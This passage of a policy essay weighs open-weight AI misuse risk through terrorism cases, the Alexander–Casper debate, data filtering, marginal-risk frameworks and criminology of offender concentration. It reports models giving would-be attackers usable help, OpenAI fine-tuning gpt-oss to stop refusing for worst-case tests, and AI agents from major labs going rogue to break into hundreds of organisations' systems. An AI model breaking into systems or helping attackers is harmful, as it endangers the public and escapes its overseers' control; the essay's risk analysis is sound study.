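Extrapolating from common attacks to rare ones is also risky. In a 2009 report to the Pentagon, the scientific advisory panel JASON wrote that nobody can validate models of rare events that have not occurred, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). JASON then assumed that rare attacks lie on a continuum with common ones and calculated a chance of about 7% of another attack on the scale of September 2001 within ten years. The panel had reservations about this calculation.

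A power law fitted to past attacks mostly describes bombs and guns, which harm only people within their reach. A contagious disease used as a weapon can keep spreading, so the curve could badly understate the risk. It could also overstate the risk if almost nobody can make such a weapon. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the mistake of inferring future risk only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think the main difficulty with frontier AI is that analysts cannot even list all the catastrophes to which they would need to assign probabilities.

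When reliable statistics are lacking, multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss can make almost any policy look justified. Evidence about people who have attempted mass killing is a useful check on such guesses.

### Aum Shinrikyo and other attackers

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is a real example of Bostrom's residual. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. The sect had thousands of followers, several trained scientists, its own laboratories and, by most accounts, hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s members released biological agents several times, and nobody is known to have died. But on 20 March 1995 members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

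Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study, found that the sect's biological programme failed despite its intent and money, and that its members had great difficulty spreading the agents they made. They also found that serious failures came before and alongside the sect's successes, so a group's record of failure is poor evidence that it will keep failing.

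The case gives some support to both sides. A sect with far more money and expertise than a lone user of an open model failed with biological weapons, which suggests that the obstacles are large. But a model might have helped with some of them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a warning from the think tank CNAS that AI could help groups acquire biological agents by troubleshooting failed experiments. A model would have helped less with other obstacles, such as laboratory accidents or police attention. How much risk a model adds depends on which obstacles were decisive, and one case is not enough to determine that.

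Groups like Aum are also rare. Bostrom also names al-Qaeda, which likewise sought nuclear and biological weapons. Some of the events considered in GovAI's bioterrorism study have never happened, so the study supplements its historical cases with comparisons from other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. A count of past plotters is a poor guide in any case. Some people may never have tried because they knew they lacked the skill, and a model that supplied it could lead them to try.

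Most terrorists have shown more interest in simpler technology. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* describes many of the feared uses of AI as still hypothetical and notes that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Broekaret and Clarke, in *Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, call for a sober reading of the Islamic State's record with new technology, but they also say counterterrorism agencies should not overlook extreme surprises and open-source models.

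Terrorists do use AI, however. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated it into combat and daily operations. In July 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist activity. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help, and open models without their safeguards complied with nearly every request. The test did not measure whether anybody could carry out an attack with the answers, which is where Aum failed.

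On this evidence, some people want to cause mass casualties, and very few of them have had the means. That is enough to reject the idea that a large benign majority makes catastrophe impossible, but not to quantify the risk.

### Alexander's case for waiting

In an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that open models will help criminals but thinks that people worried about AI should not put their effort into a ban. He argues that September 2001 and COVID made it clear that the public hates to prepare for disasters but loves to react, or overreact, once they begin. He concludes that campaigning for action in advance takes a lot of effort and usually fails. In his view, it makes sense only if it would be too late to act once harm is visible.

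In his view, an AI takeover meets that condition because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking does not meet it, because criminals would use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

Bioterrorism worries Alexander more, but he takes comfort in how incompetent most bioterrorists are. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and the list omits people whom police caught before they released anything. Most of the classic agents do not scale to mass killing. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first sign would be something like a poisoning campaign by post that kills two people instead of one, and he expects governments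 to panic then and "ban everything".

The strongest objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack in the short period between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He calls this a real risk, but thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm people even if AI doesn't have that effect.

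How serious the objection is depends on three quantities. Let λ be the number of AI-assisted attempts per year, r the fraction in which investigators recognise that AI helped, and T the length of the period in years. If attempts occur at random,

**Chance of no warning = e^(−λrT)**

Suppose the period lasts one year. With one attempt every two years and perfect detection, the chance of no warning is 61%. With two attempts a year, it falls to 14%, but it rises to 37% if investigators recognise AI's role in only half of those attempts. These inputs are invented, but they show that Alexander's argument depends on attempts becoming fairly common before they become very deadly.

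Detection may be the weakest part of his argument. If a model's help led an attacker to kill two people instead of one, nobody could tell from the death toll. The provider of a hosted model might find the conversation in its logs, but with an open model investigators would need a confession or the attacker's computer. AI's role does sometimes come to light. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* begins with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, and who allegedly used AI in the planning. But police intervened before an attack in that case, and it doesn't show how many cases they miss.

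His prediction about governments has some support in an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), which warns AI companies that a major AI-enabled attack would make heavy-handed regulation more likely, including limits on distributing models. A ban could not recall copies that people already have. Those copies matter less if they can only double an attacker's effectiveness, but their owners could still improve them with further training and better tools. Alexander also notes that the best open-weight models come from China, so a ban would have to cover developers in other countries.

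### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three other researchers. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper covers mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

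In the interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. He predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

This prediction is less specific to open models than it may appear. Those two groups include almost every capable model except well-protected hosted ones, so the prediction is largely that good safeguards work. It would be wrong if the attackers had used a hosted model with strong filters and monitoring. If it were right, that would not show whether open weights were the bigger problem.

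Casper and Alexander disagree mainly about timing. Casper wants companies and governments to act before the first major attack, while Alexander would let smaller attacks create the political will. But Casper told Pazzanese that if prevention failed, he hoped the paper would speed up an informed discussion afterwards and help prevent a second or third attack. Both men think governments might act only after people have been hurt. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

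Events in 2026 partly test Alexander's theory. Pazzanese reports that AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went rogue during the year and broke into the systems of hundreds of companies and public bodies. Casper said that recent events had done much to provoke a reckoning among the public and policymakers. Alexander predicts this kind of reaction, but the agents belonged to the big companies, so the reaction need not lead to rules for open weights.

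Casper has the better argument about biology. Alexander's plan works only if, before a large attack, a small one occurs, investigators correctly trace it to AI, and an effective response follows. Each step is plausible, but if any one fails, a very large number of people could die. Waiting is much easier to defend for hacking, where attacks are frequent and most losses are recoverable.

### Removing a capability for everyone

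If a few unidentifiable users decide the risk, the obvious option for a developer who still wants to release the weights is to remove the dangerous capability for everyone, usually by filtering the training data.

In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described an experiment in which he and colleagues filtered biohazard-related material out of a model's training data. The resulting model was about ten times as resistant to tampering as models with earlier defences added after training, which typically fail after a few dozen or at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Elsewhere, they found that filtering seems to work for whole scientific domains but does much less to change simple tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

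Hacking ability is harder to isolate from a model's other skills. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming ability, which the company had good reason to preserve. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem for data filtering.

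For a criminal, a model that scores 81% is still a large improvement on one that scores 33%. For a benign user, the loss depends on the job, and someone who builds websites may never notice it. But a security tester who has permission to attack a client's system needs the same skills as a criminal, and if the score is the share of tasks the model completes, the model's failure rate has doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Small organisations without special access to a stronger hosted model would be affected most. Hugging Face's staff needed a model that would work with real attack commands, and one with less knowledge of attacks might have served them worse.

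Benign users therefore still matter to the calculation, because they pay for the precaution. Suppose a removal costs a million security workers $100 each per year, or $100 million in total, and protects against a disaster that would cost $100 billion. It breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A removal that hardly slows attackers down would fail this test, even if the disaster were entirely realistic.

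In biology, the drawbacks of filtering are probably smaller relative to the danger, because few people need dangerous details about pathogens. But the filter that Casper and colleagues describe also discarded many harmless documents, so students and doctors may get worse answers on related subjects. A vaccine researcher can partly make up for this by giving the model the relevant papers. A skilled attacker can do the same, so filtering mainly stops novices who have a motive to cause harm but would lack the means without a capable model.

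Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters for weapons-related training data, and for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models so that retraining cannot easily restore it. It also recommends screening further along the supply chain, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. Bostrom similarly proposed in 2019 that a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, so that customers would not need their own machines. Such controls apply to the small number of people who order biological materials and leave everyone else's model intact. Software attacks have no equivalent bottleneck, because an attacker who has a computer and a downloaded model does not need to order anything else.

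## The view that only the added risk counts

Many researchers judge the release of a model by its added risk, the harm it causes beyond what would happen with the tools already available. Someone who downloads a new model to commit fraud, for example, may have been committing fraud for years with other tools. These researchers therefore think that neither the share of benign users nor the worst imaginable user is enough to determine how risky a release is. On this view, a model that thousands of criminals use could be safe to release if it does nothing for them that an older model doesn't, while one with very few malicious users could be dangerous if it lets them do something new.

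### Harm with and without the release

Let M be the number of malicious users of any tool, and let X be, as before, the loss per malicious user, here counted over a year. M₁ and X₁ are the values if the developer releases the model, and M₀ and X₀ are the values if the developer does not.

**Added risk = M₁X₁ − M₀X₀**

Suppose that 10,000 fraudsters each cause $50,000 of losses a year with existing tools, or $500 million in total. A new open-weight model raises the losses each of them causes by 4%, to $52,000, and draws in 500 newcomers who each cause the same amount. Total losses rise to $546 million. If all the fraudsters switch to the new model, the harm done with it comes to $546 million, but the release has added only $46 million.

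If a release is judged only by the extra harm it lets criminals do, then defenders' use of it should count only for the extra harm it averts. A security team that already finds software flaws with a stronger hosted model averts little extra harm with an open one. Open weights add most for defenders who cannot get the help they need from hosted models, as happened to Hugging Face's staff in July 2026.

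Nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had kept the model private, so evaluators compare what different models can do and treat the difference as a rough guide to harm. The result depends heavily on the baseline. The same model might add a lot to what an attacker can find with a search engine, a little to what older open-weight models offer, and nothing to what the best hosted model offers, provided the attacker can get past the hosted model's safeguards.

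### The 2024 framework and the NTIA report

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the best-known version of this view. They propose six steps for assessing any kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters and laws.
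4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

No step calls for the benign share, although users who build or run defences can affect the fifth.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six, the GovAI paper that advised against openly releasing some highly capable models, had not established how much cyber risk already existed. They noted that an incomplete study could still be right but could not by itself show that open models had increased the risk.

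They then applied the steps to two kinds of misuse, and the results show that the added-risk view does not always favour release. They judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems first, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for malicious searches. They judged the added risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop and simpler face-swapping software had existed for years, but people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run the fine-tuned model on a laptop or phone.

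The low rating for software flaws depended on the paper's stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can build working exploits from start to finish without human help, which makes those assumptions look much weaker. The six steps are still useful, but anyone who cites the 2024 rating as current is relying on outdated assumptions.

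The US government adopted a similar approach in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, advised President Biden on open-weight models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from models whose weights are already public. The last condition is included because a restriction can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

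NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended monitoring, with thresholds at which the government would consider acting. Its report supported developers' freedom to publish weights at the time and is sometimes cited as an endorsement of open release, but it also warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

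The evidence about added risk has also changed. NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. A year later, OpenAI was treating one of its hosted models, ChatGPT Agent, as possibly able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. NTIA had noted that most research covers models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

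### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to get such evidence before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Most developers had tested how often their open models refused harmful requests, which indicates little about a model that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with competing models.

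The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer expert questions, and had it find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal with hacking software and trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

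The training helped a good deal in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On OpenAI's four tests, it beat the company's hosted model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

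In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. The model scored below o3 on every test and, like o3, failed every exercise in a simulated network unless it had hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably be noticed making them against a live system.

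The test assumes that the user is malicious, so its scores don't depend on the share of benign users or the number of malicious ones. It estimates how capable an attacker could become with the model, which is one component of X. An analyst still has to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would have done without the model.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models to be dangerous, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But the biology tests also compared it with a version of o3 that never refuses, which the public cannot use. They chose this version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If o3's real safeguards stop some attackers, gpt-oss helps those attackers more than the comparison suggests. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since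 it used the results in deciding to release its own model.

A gap of a few points on a test can also mean a sizable difference in risk. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. The attack then succeeds about 11% of the time. At 85% per step, it succeeds about 20% of the time. Most of the biology tests cover individual steps, and nobody knows how scores on them translate into completed attacks.

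### How far open models trail closed ones

A more common way to describe the baseline is the delay between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model with similar skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the delay for hacking skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

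AISI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. The attack on one of these networks, which has about 20 machines, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success in them doesn't imply success against a well-protected company.

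The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and at hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that the successor, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had in the spring.

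| Source | Open-weight model | Skill measured | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

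Epoch AI used a different index, so the larger figure for GLM-5.3 does not show that the delay has grown since July. The sources also disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking or overall. CAISI found a longer delay overall than in hacking, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average overall delay of only four months since January 2026. The evidence does not support an estimate more precise than about half a year, give or take a few months.

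A delay of months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far each got towards a full exploit. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, against 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking skills. Two weeks earlier, Uren (2026) had published an article about such restrictions under the headline *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That claim was premature on CAISI's figures, but it was closer to the truth by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index, against 165 for Mythos Preview, although some of the scores come from only a few tests.

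The added risk also depends on whether criminals can use the hosted models' capabilities. CAISI switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but ordinary customers face the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help develop an exploit when the request did not mention a criminal purpose. An open model half a year behind the hosted ones can therefore add a lot to what an attacker can do if hosted services would block them, but nothing if they know how to get around the blocks.

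A release can also add risk by making existing capabilities cheaper, which a comparison of test scores would not show. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A criminal with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro.

According to AISI, the delay matters in practice because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. How much they can achieve in half a year depends on who has that access and how quickly they repair their systems.

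### Many small steps

The main objection to the added-risk view is that a series of releases can do great harm even if each adds little to the one before. Suppose misuse of open models costs $1 billion a year, and developers may release a new model if it raises this cost by no more than 15% over the latest open model. If each new model raises it by 10%, every release passes.

| Release | Yearly harm | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the starting point |
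|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.00 billion | – | – |
| 1st | $1.10 billion | 10% | 10% |
| 4th | $1.46 billion | 10% | 46% |
| 5th | $1.61 billion | 10% | 61% |
| 12th | $3.14 billion | 10% | 214% |

After twelve releases, harm has more than tripled, and no developer has broken the rule. The last release adds about $285 million in harm, nearly three times as much as the first, but it looks no worse because its developer compares it with a higher baseline. If several companies take turns releasing models, each can truthfully say that its rivals' models are almost as dangerous.

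Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk, because risk could reach dangerous levels over a series of releases without any obvious jump. Tse and colleagues likewise warn that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

Defenders of the added-risk view can reply that the comparison is still correct for any single decision. If a government blocks the twelfth release, it prevents $285 million of harm a year, not $2.14 billion, because people still have the first eleven models. Blaming the last developer for the whole rise would make its model look far worse than it is, and could deprive benign users of a useful tool for a small gain in safety.

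This reply is right about the twelfth release on its own, but it leaves out how a release affects later decisions. Under the 15% rule, the fifth model becomes the baseline for the sixth, which might otherwise have failed the test. The fifth model's true added risk therefore includes some of the harm from the later releases it makes permissible. Added risk also depends on timing. If a rival would have published an equally capable model three months later, the release adds only three months of harm, but the rival can make the same argument about its own release.

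One solution is to compare every release with a fixed baseline. If the rule in the example allowed harm to rise by at most 50% above the starting point, the fourth release would pass and the fifth would fail. Regulators cannot measure yearly harm that precisely, but they could use a fixed level of capability instead. CAISI already places models from different years on one scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold rise in the odds of solving a task. Ten releases that each gained 40 points would raise a model's chance of solving a hard task from 9% to 50%. The first release would raise it only from 9% to about 11%, and some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error larger than that increase.

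Tse and colleagues propose absolute limits instead. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, including risk from uncensored variants. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line for a particular danger, such as biological weapons. They also want developers to review periodically whether to change the threshold in light of the cumulative trend.

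But the framework still uses a moving baseline when it recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, because that frontier rises every few months. A model that is half a year behind today would have been at the frontier half a year ago, when the same framework would have required far more testing. The lighter checks are safe only if the red lines are specific enough to catch dangerous models that are well below the frontier.

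Fixed limits also have a drawback when only some developers observe them. Once one developer has crossed a limit and published the weights, criminals already have an equivalent of the model that other developers are withholding. Those developers' benign users then lose the benefits for little reduction in harm. A limit does the most good if every developer near the frontier, in every country, observes it before anyone crosses it.

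## How much crime is committed by how few people

Some people who misuse a released model do far more of the added harm than others. Criminologists have measured this kind of inequality, called offender concentration, for decades. Their figures are a useful check on the intuition that a population of almost entirely decent people must be safe.

### Boys in Philadelphia and adults in Sweden

The best-known study is *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), in which Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin examined the police records of all boys who were born in Philadelphia in 1945 and still lived there ten years later. Boys with at least five police contacts, whom they called chronic offenders, made up 6% of the cohort and had about 52% of its police contacts. About a third of the cohort had at least one police contact, and chronic offenders made up 18% of that group.

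A violent-crime conviction is a much stricter measure than a police contact. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, used national registers to study 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. They counted convictions from 1973 to 2004 for crimes such as assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but left out sexual offences. In this population, 3.9% had at least one conviction. The 1.0% with three or more accounted for 63% of these convictions, and the 0.12% with eleven or more accounted for 20%.

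So 96% of these Swedes had no violent conviction, and the rest still accumulated 234,383 of them.

### Two curves

Studies of how unevenly people commit crime are hard to compare because they use different cut-offs. In *Compared to what?*, Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017) report a systematic review that their group at the University of Cincinnati carried out to get around this. The group found 73 studies and based its main results on the 30 that gave at least two points on the distribution, such as the shares of crime committed by the worst 5% and the worst 20% of people. It turned each result into a percentage of people and the percentage of crime they committed (6 and 52 for the Philadelphia boys). It then sorted these pairs into bins by the percentage of people, took the median percentage of crime in each bin, and fitted a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, each doubling of the share of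 people adds the same number of percentage points to the share of crime.

The group drew one curve for whole populations, including people with no recorded crime, and another for offenders alone.

| Most active part of the group | Share of crime, whole population | Share of crime, offenders only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 66% | about 41% |
| 20% | about 80% | about 58% |

The most active 10% of offenders committed between 37% and 43% of the crime, whether the studies covered men or women, young people or adults, the United States or other countries, although few studies covered women.

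The two curves differ mainly because most people commit no recorded crime. In the population studies, an average of 73% of people had none. A town of 100 people with that average has 27 offenders, so the most active 10% of the town is 10 of those 27, or the most active 37% of offenders. On the offenders' curve, doubling the share of offenders adds about 17 percentage points to their share of crime, so the most active 37% commit roughly 73% of crime. This is fairly close to the 66% on the population curve, given that the two curves draw on different sets of studies.

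A model's user base, like a whole population, includes both harmless and malicious people. Adding harmless people changes the population curve but not the offenders' curve. If 900 law-abiding people move to the town of 100, the most active 10% of residents will include every offender and commit all of the crime, even though nobody's behavior has changed. For a model with a malicious share of 1% or less, the population curve adds no information beyond the benign share. The offenders' curve is more informative because it shows how unequally malicious users contribute to the harm, and therefore how much harm stopping the worst of them could prevent.

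The 41% is an average, and real groups can be well above it. *The ‘Wicked and the Redeemable’* (Spencer, 2023), a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, found that prolific offenders were 9% of the nearly six million people convicted between 2000 and 2021 and received more than half of all convictions. The Cincinnati researchers also fitted the same type of curve to every group, so they could not have detected a group whose crimes follow a different pattern.

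### Concentration by arithmetic and by luck

Some concentration is inevitable when there are fewer crimes than people. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, illustrate this with an example of ten places and five crimes. Even if the crimes are spread as evenly as possible, five places have one each and five have none, so 40% of the places have 80% of the crime. They note that research on individual offenders has the same problem.

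New York had 295 homicides in 2018 and about 119,000 street segments (the stretches of street between two intersections). Even if no two homicides had happened on the same segment, 0.25% of segments would have accounted for all of them (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020, *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*). Leaving out the segments without crime does not fully solve this problem, because chance alone makes some places look worse. When Chalfin and colleagues scattered 1,000 imaginary crimes at random over 1,000 segments, about a third of the segments that had any crime ended up with half of it. Some of the 41% on the offenders' curve is probably due to chance in the same way.

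They correct for this by comparing the real distribution with a random one. In New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, they found that most types of crime were still concentrated, but less than earlier research had suggested. If the 234,383 convictions in Sweden had been spread across the population at random, the 1% of people with the most convictions would have received about 15% of them. They actually received 63%, so most of the concentration there reflects differences between people or their circumstances.

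A small share of a model's users can cause all the harm even if no offender is worse than the others. If 100,000 of a model's 100 million users each commit one fraud of the same size, 0.1% of users cause all the harm, but banning 10% of the fraudsters would prevent 10% of the fraud. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't show that a provider need only deal with a few bad actors.

Eck and colleagues list dozens of examples of concentration outside crime, including an Irish herd in which 3% of the male fallow deer had 73% of the successful matings. They found crime about equally concentrated among offenders, victims and places, and advise researchers to assume that a phenomenon is concentrated until good data suggest otherwise. It would be surprising if AI misuse were an exception.

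Nearly all of this research relies on police and court records, which miss undetected crime. These records may understate how concentrated crime is, if the most frequent offenders are also the best at avoiding arrest, or overstate it, if police keep going back to people they already know. Falk and colleagues defend their use of convictions by pointing out that different measures of violence tend to show the same associations, even when they give different estimates of how common violence is. There is less reason to be confident about crimes committed with a downloaded model, because the model's developer has no log of them.

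### Frequent offenders and harmful offenders

These figures treat every offence of a given type as equal, and many of the studies count a shoplifting arrest the same as a murder. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman thinks this is a mistake. In *The power few* (2007), he uses the title phrase for the small percentage of people, places or other units that produce the most harm, and warns that they may not have the longest records. A man with five shoplifting convictions who misses his probation meetings is very likely to get in trouble again but very unlikely to kill anyone. Sherman proposed weighting each crime by its seriousness and adding up the weights to measure total harm.

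He and his colleagues later built such a measure, the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights each offence by the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines recommend for a first offender. Police in Northamptonshire, England, linked 39,545 people to crimes between 2010 and 2016, and the index gives a very different picture of them from a simple count of crimes.

| Share of the total | Offenders responsible, counting crimes | Offenders responsible, weighting by harm |
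|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 21.2% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 54.2% | 7.6% |

Harm is far more concentrated than crime, much as a few attacks account for a large part of the deaths from terrorism. The Northamptonshire records give two reasons for caution about targeting, even though this concentration seems to make it more attractive. About a third of the offenders in the group responsible for 80% of a year's harm had only one recorded crime in the seven years, so a list of repeat offenders would not have included them. Of the 610 people in that group in 2010, only 3.4% were in it again in 2011. Some were presumably in prison, which the records do not show, but most of each year's worst offenders were new to the group.

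The average harm per offence also fell as people's records grew longer, from 74 days of recommended imprisonment for a first offence to 36 for a twelfth. If AI users who cause harm behave like offenders in Northamptonshire, a provider that watches for users who gradually work up to serious harm could be watching for the wrong pattern.

### What a benign majority is evidence of

An observation is evidence of safety only if it is more likely when things are safe than when they are dangerous. In Sweden, 96% of people had no violent conviction, and if violence had been twice as common but equally concentrated, the figure would still have been about 92%. Similarly, an AI model that criminals have no use for and one that 100,000 criminals use every day could both have more than 99.9% benign users. Knowing only that nearly all of a model's users mean well is therefore very little help in determining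 which kind of model it is.

A benign majority is weak evidence that misuse risk is low. If a survey found that 20% of the people who downloaded a model were using it for fraud, that would be alarming, so ruling it out is mildly reassuring. But hardly anyone expected fraud to be that common, so this should not change many minds.

The concentration of crime among a few offenders also does not imply that a model's users include a dangerous minority large enough to matter. The curves show how a given amount of crime is divided among people, not how much crime there is, so a quiet village and a violent city can have identical curves.

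These figures also describe crimes that take time and physical effort. The most frequently convicted person in the Swedish data had 80 violent convictions, and few people could commit thousands of assaults. A fraudster who automates the work can approach thousands of victims a day. That could make crime with AI more concentrated than ordinary crime, because the most skilled and energetic offenders would no longer be limited by time. It could also make it less concentrated if models mostly help novices catch up. Comparable figures for cybercriminals are scarce, partly because one person can use many names and a single campaign can have victims in dozens of countries. Eck and colleagues' nearest example is misogynistic abuse on Twitter, much of which came from a few participants.

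### Finding the few

If a small number of people do most of the harm, stopping them should be an efficient way to reduce it. Criminal justice has tested this idea as selective incapacitation, the policy of locking up the most active offenders for longer and others for less time. The most influential proposal, described in *Criminal Careers and Career Criminals* (National Academy Press, 1986), came from Peter Greenwood of the RAND Corporation. In 1982 he estimated that California could cut robberies by 20% without holding more prisoners if it used a simple seven-item scale to pick out the offenders who committed the most crimes.

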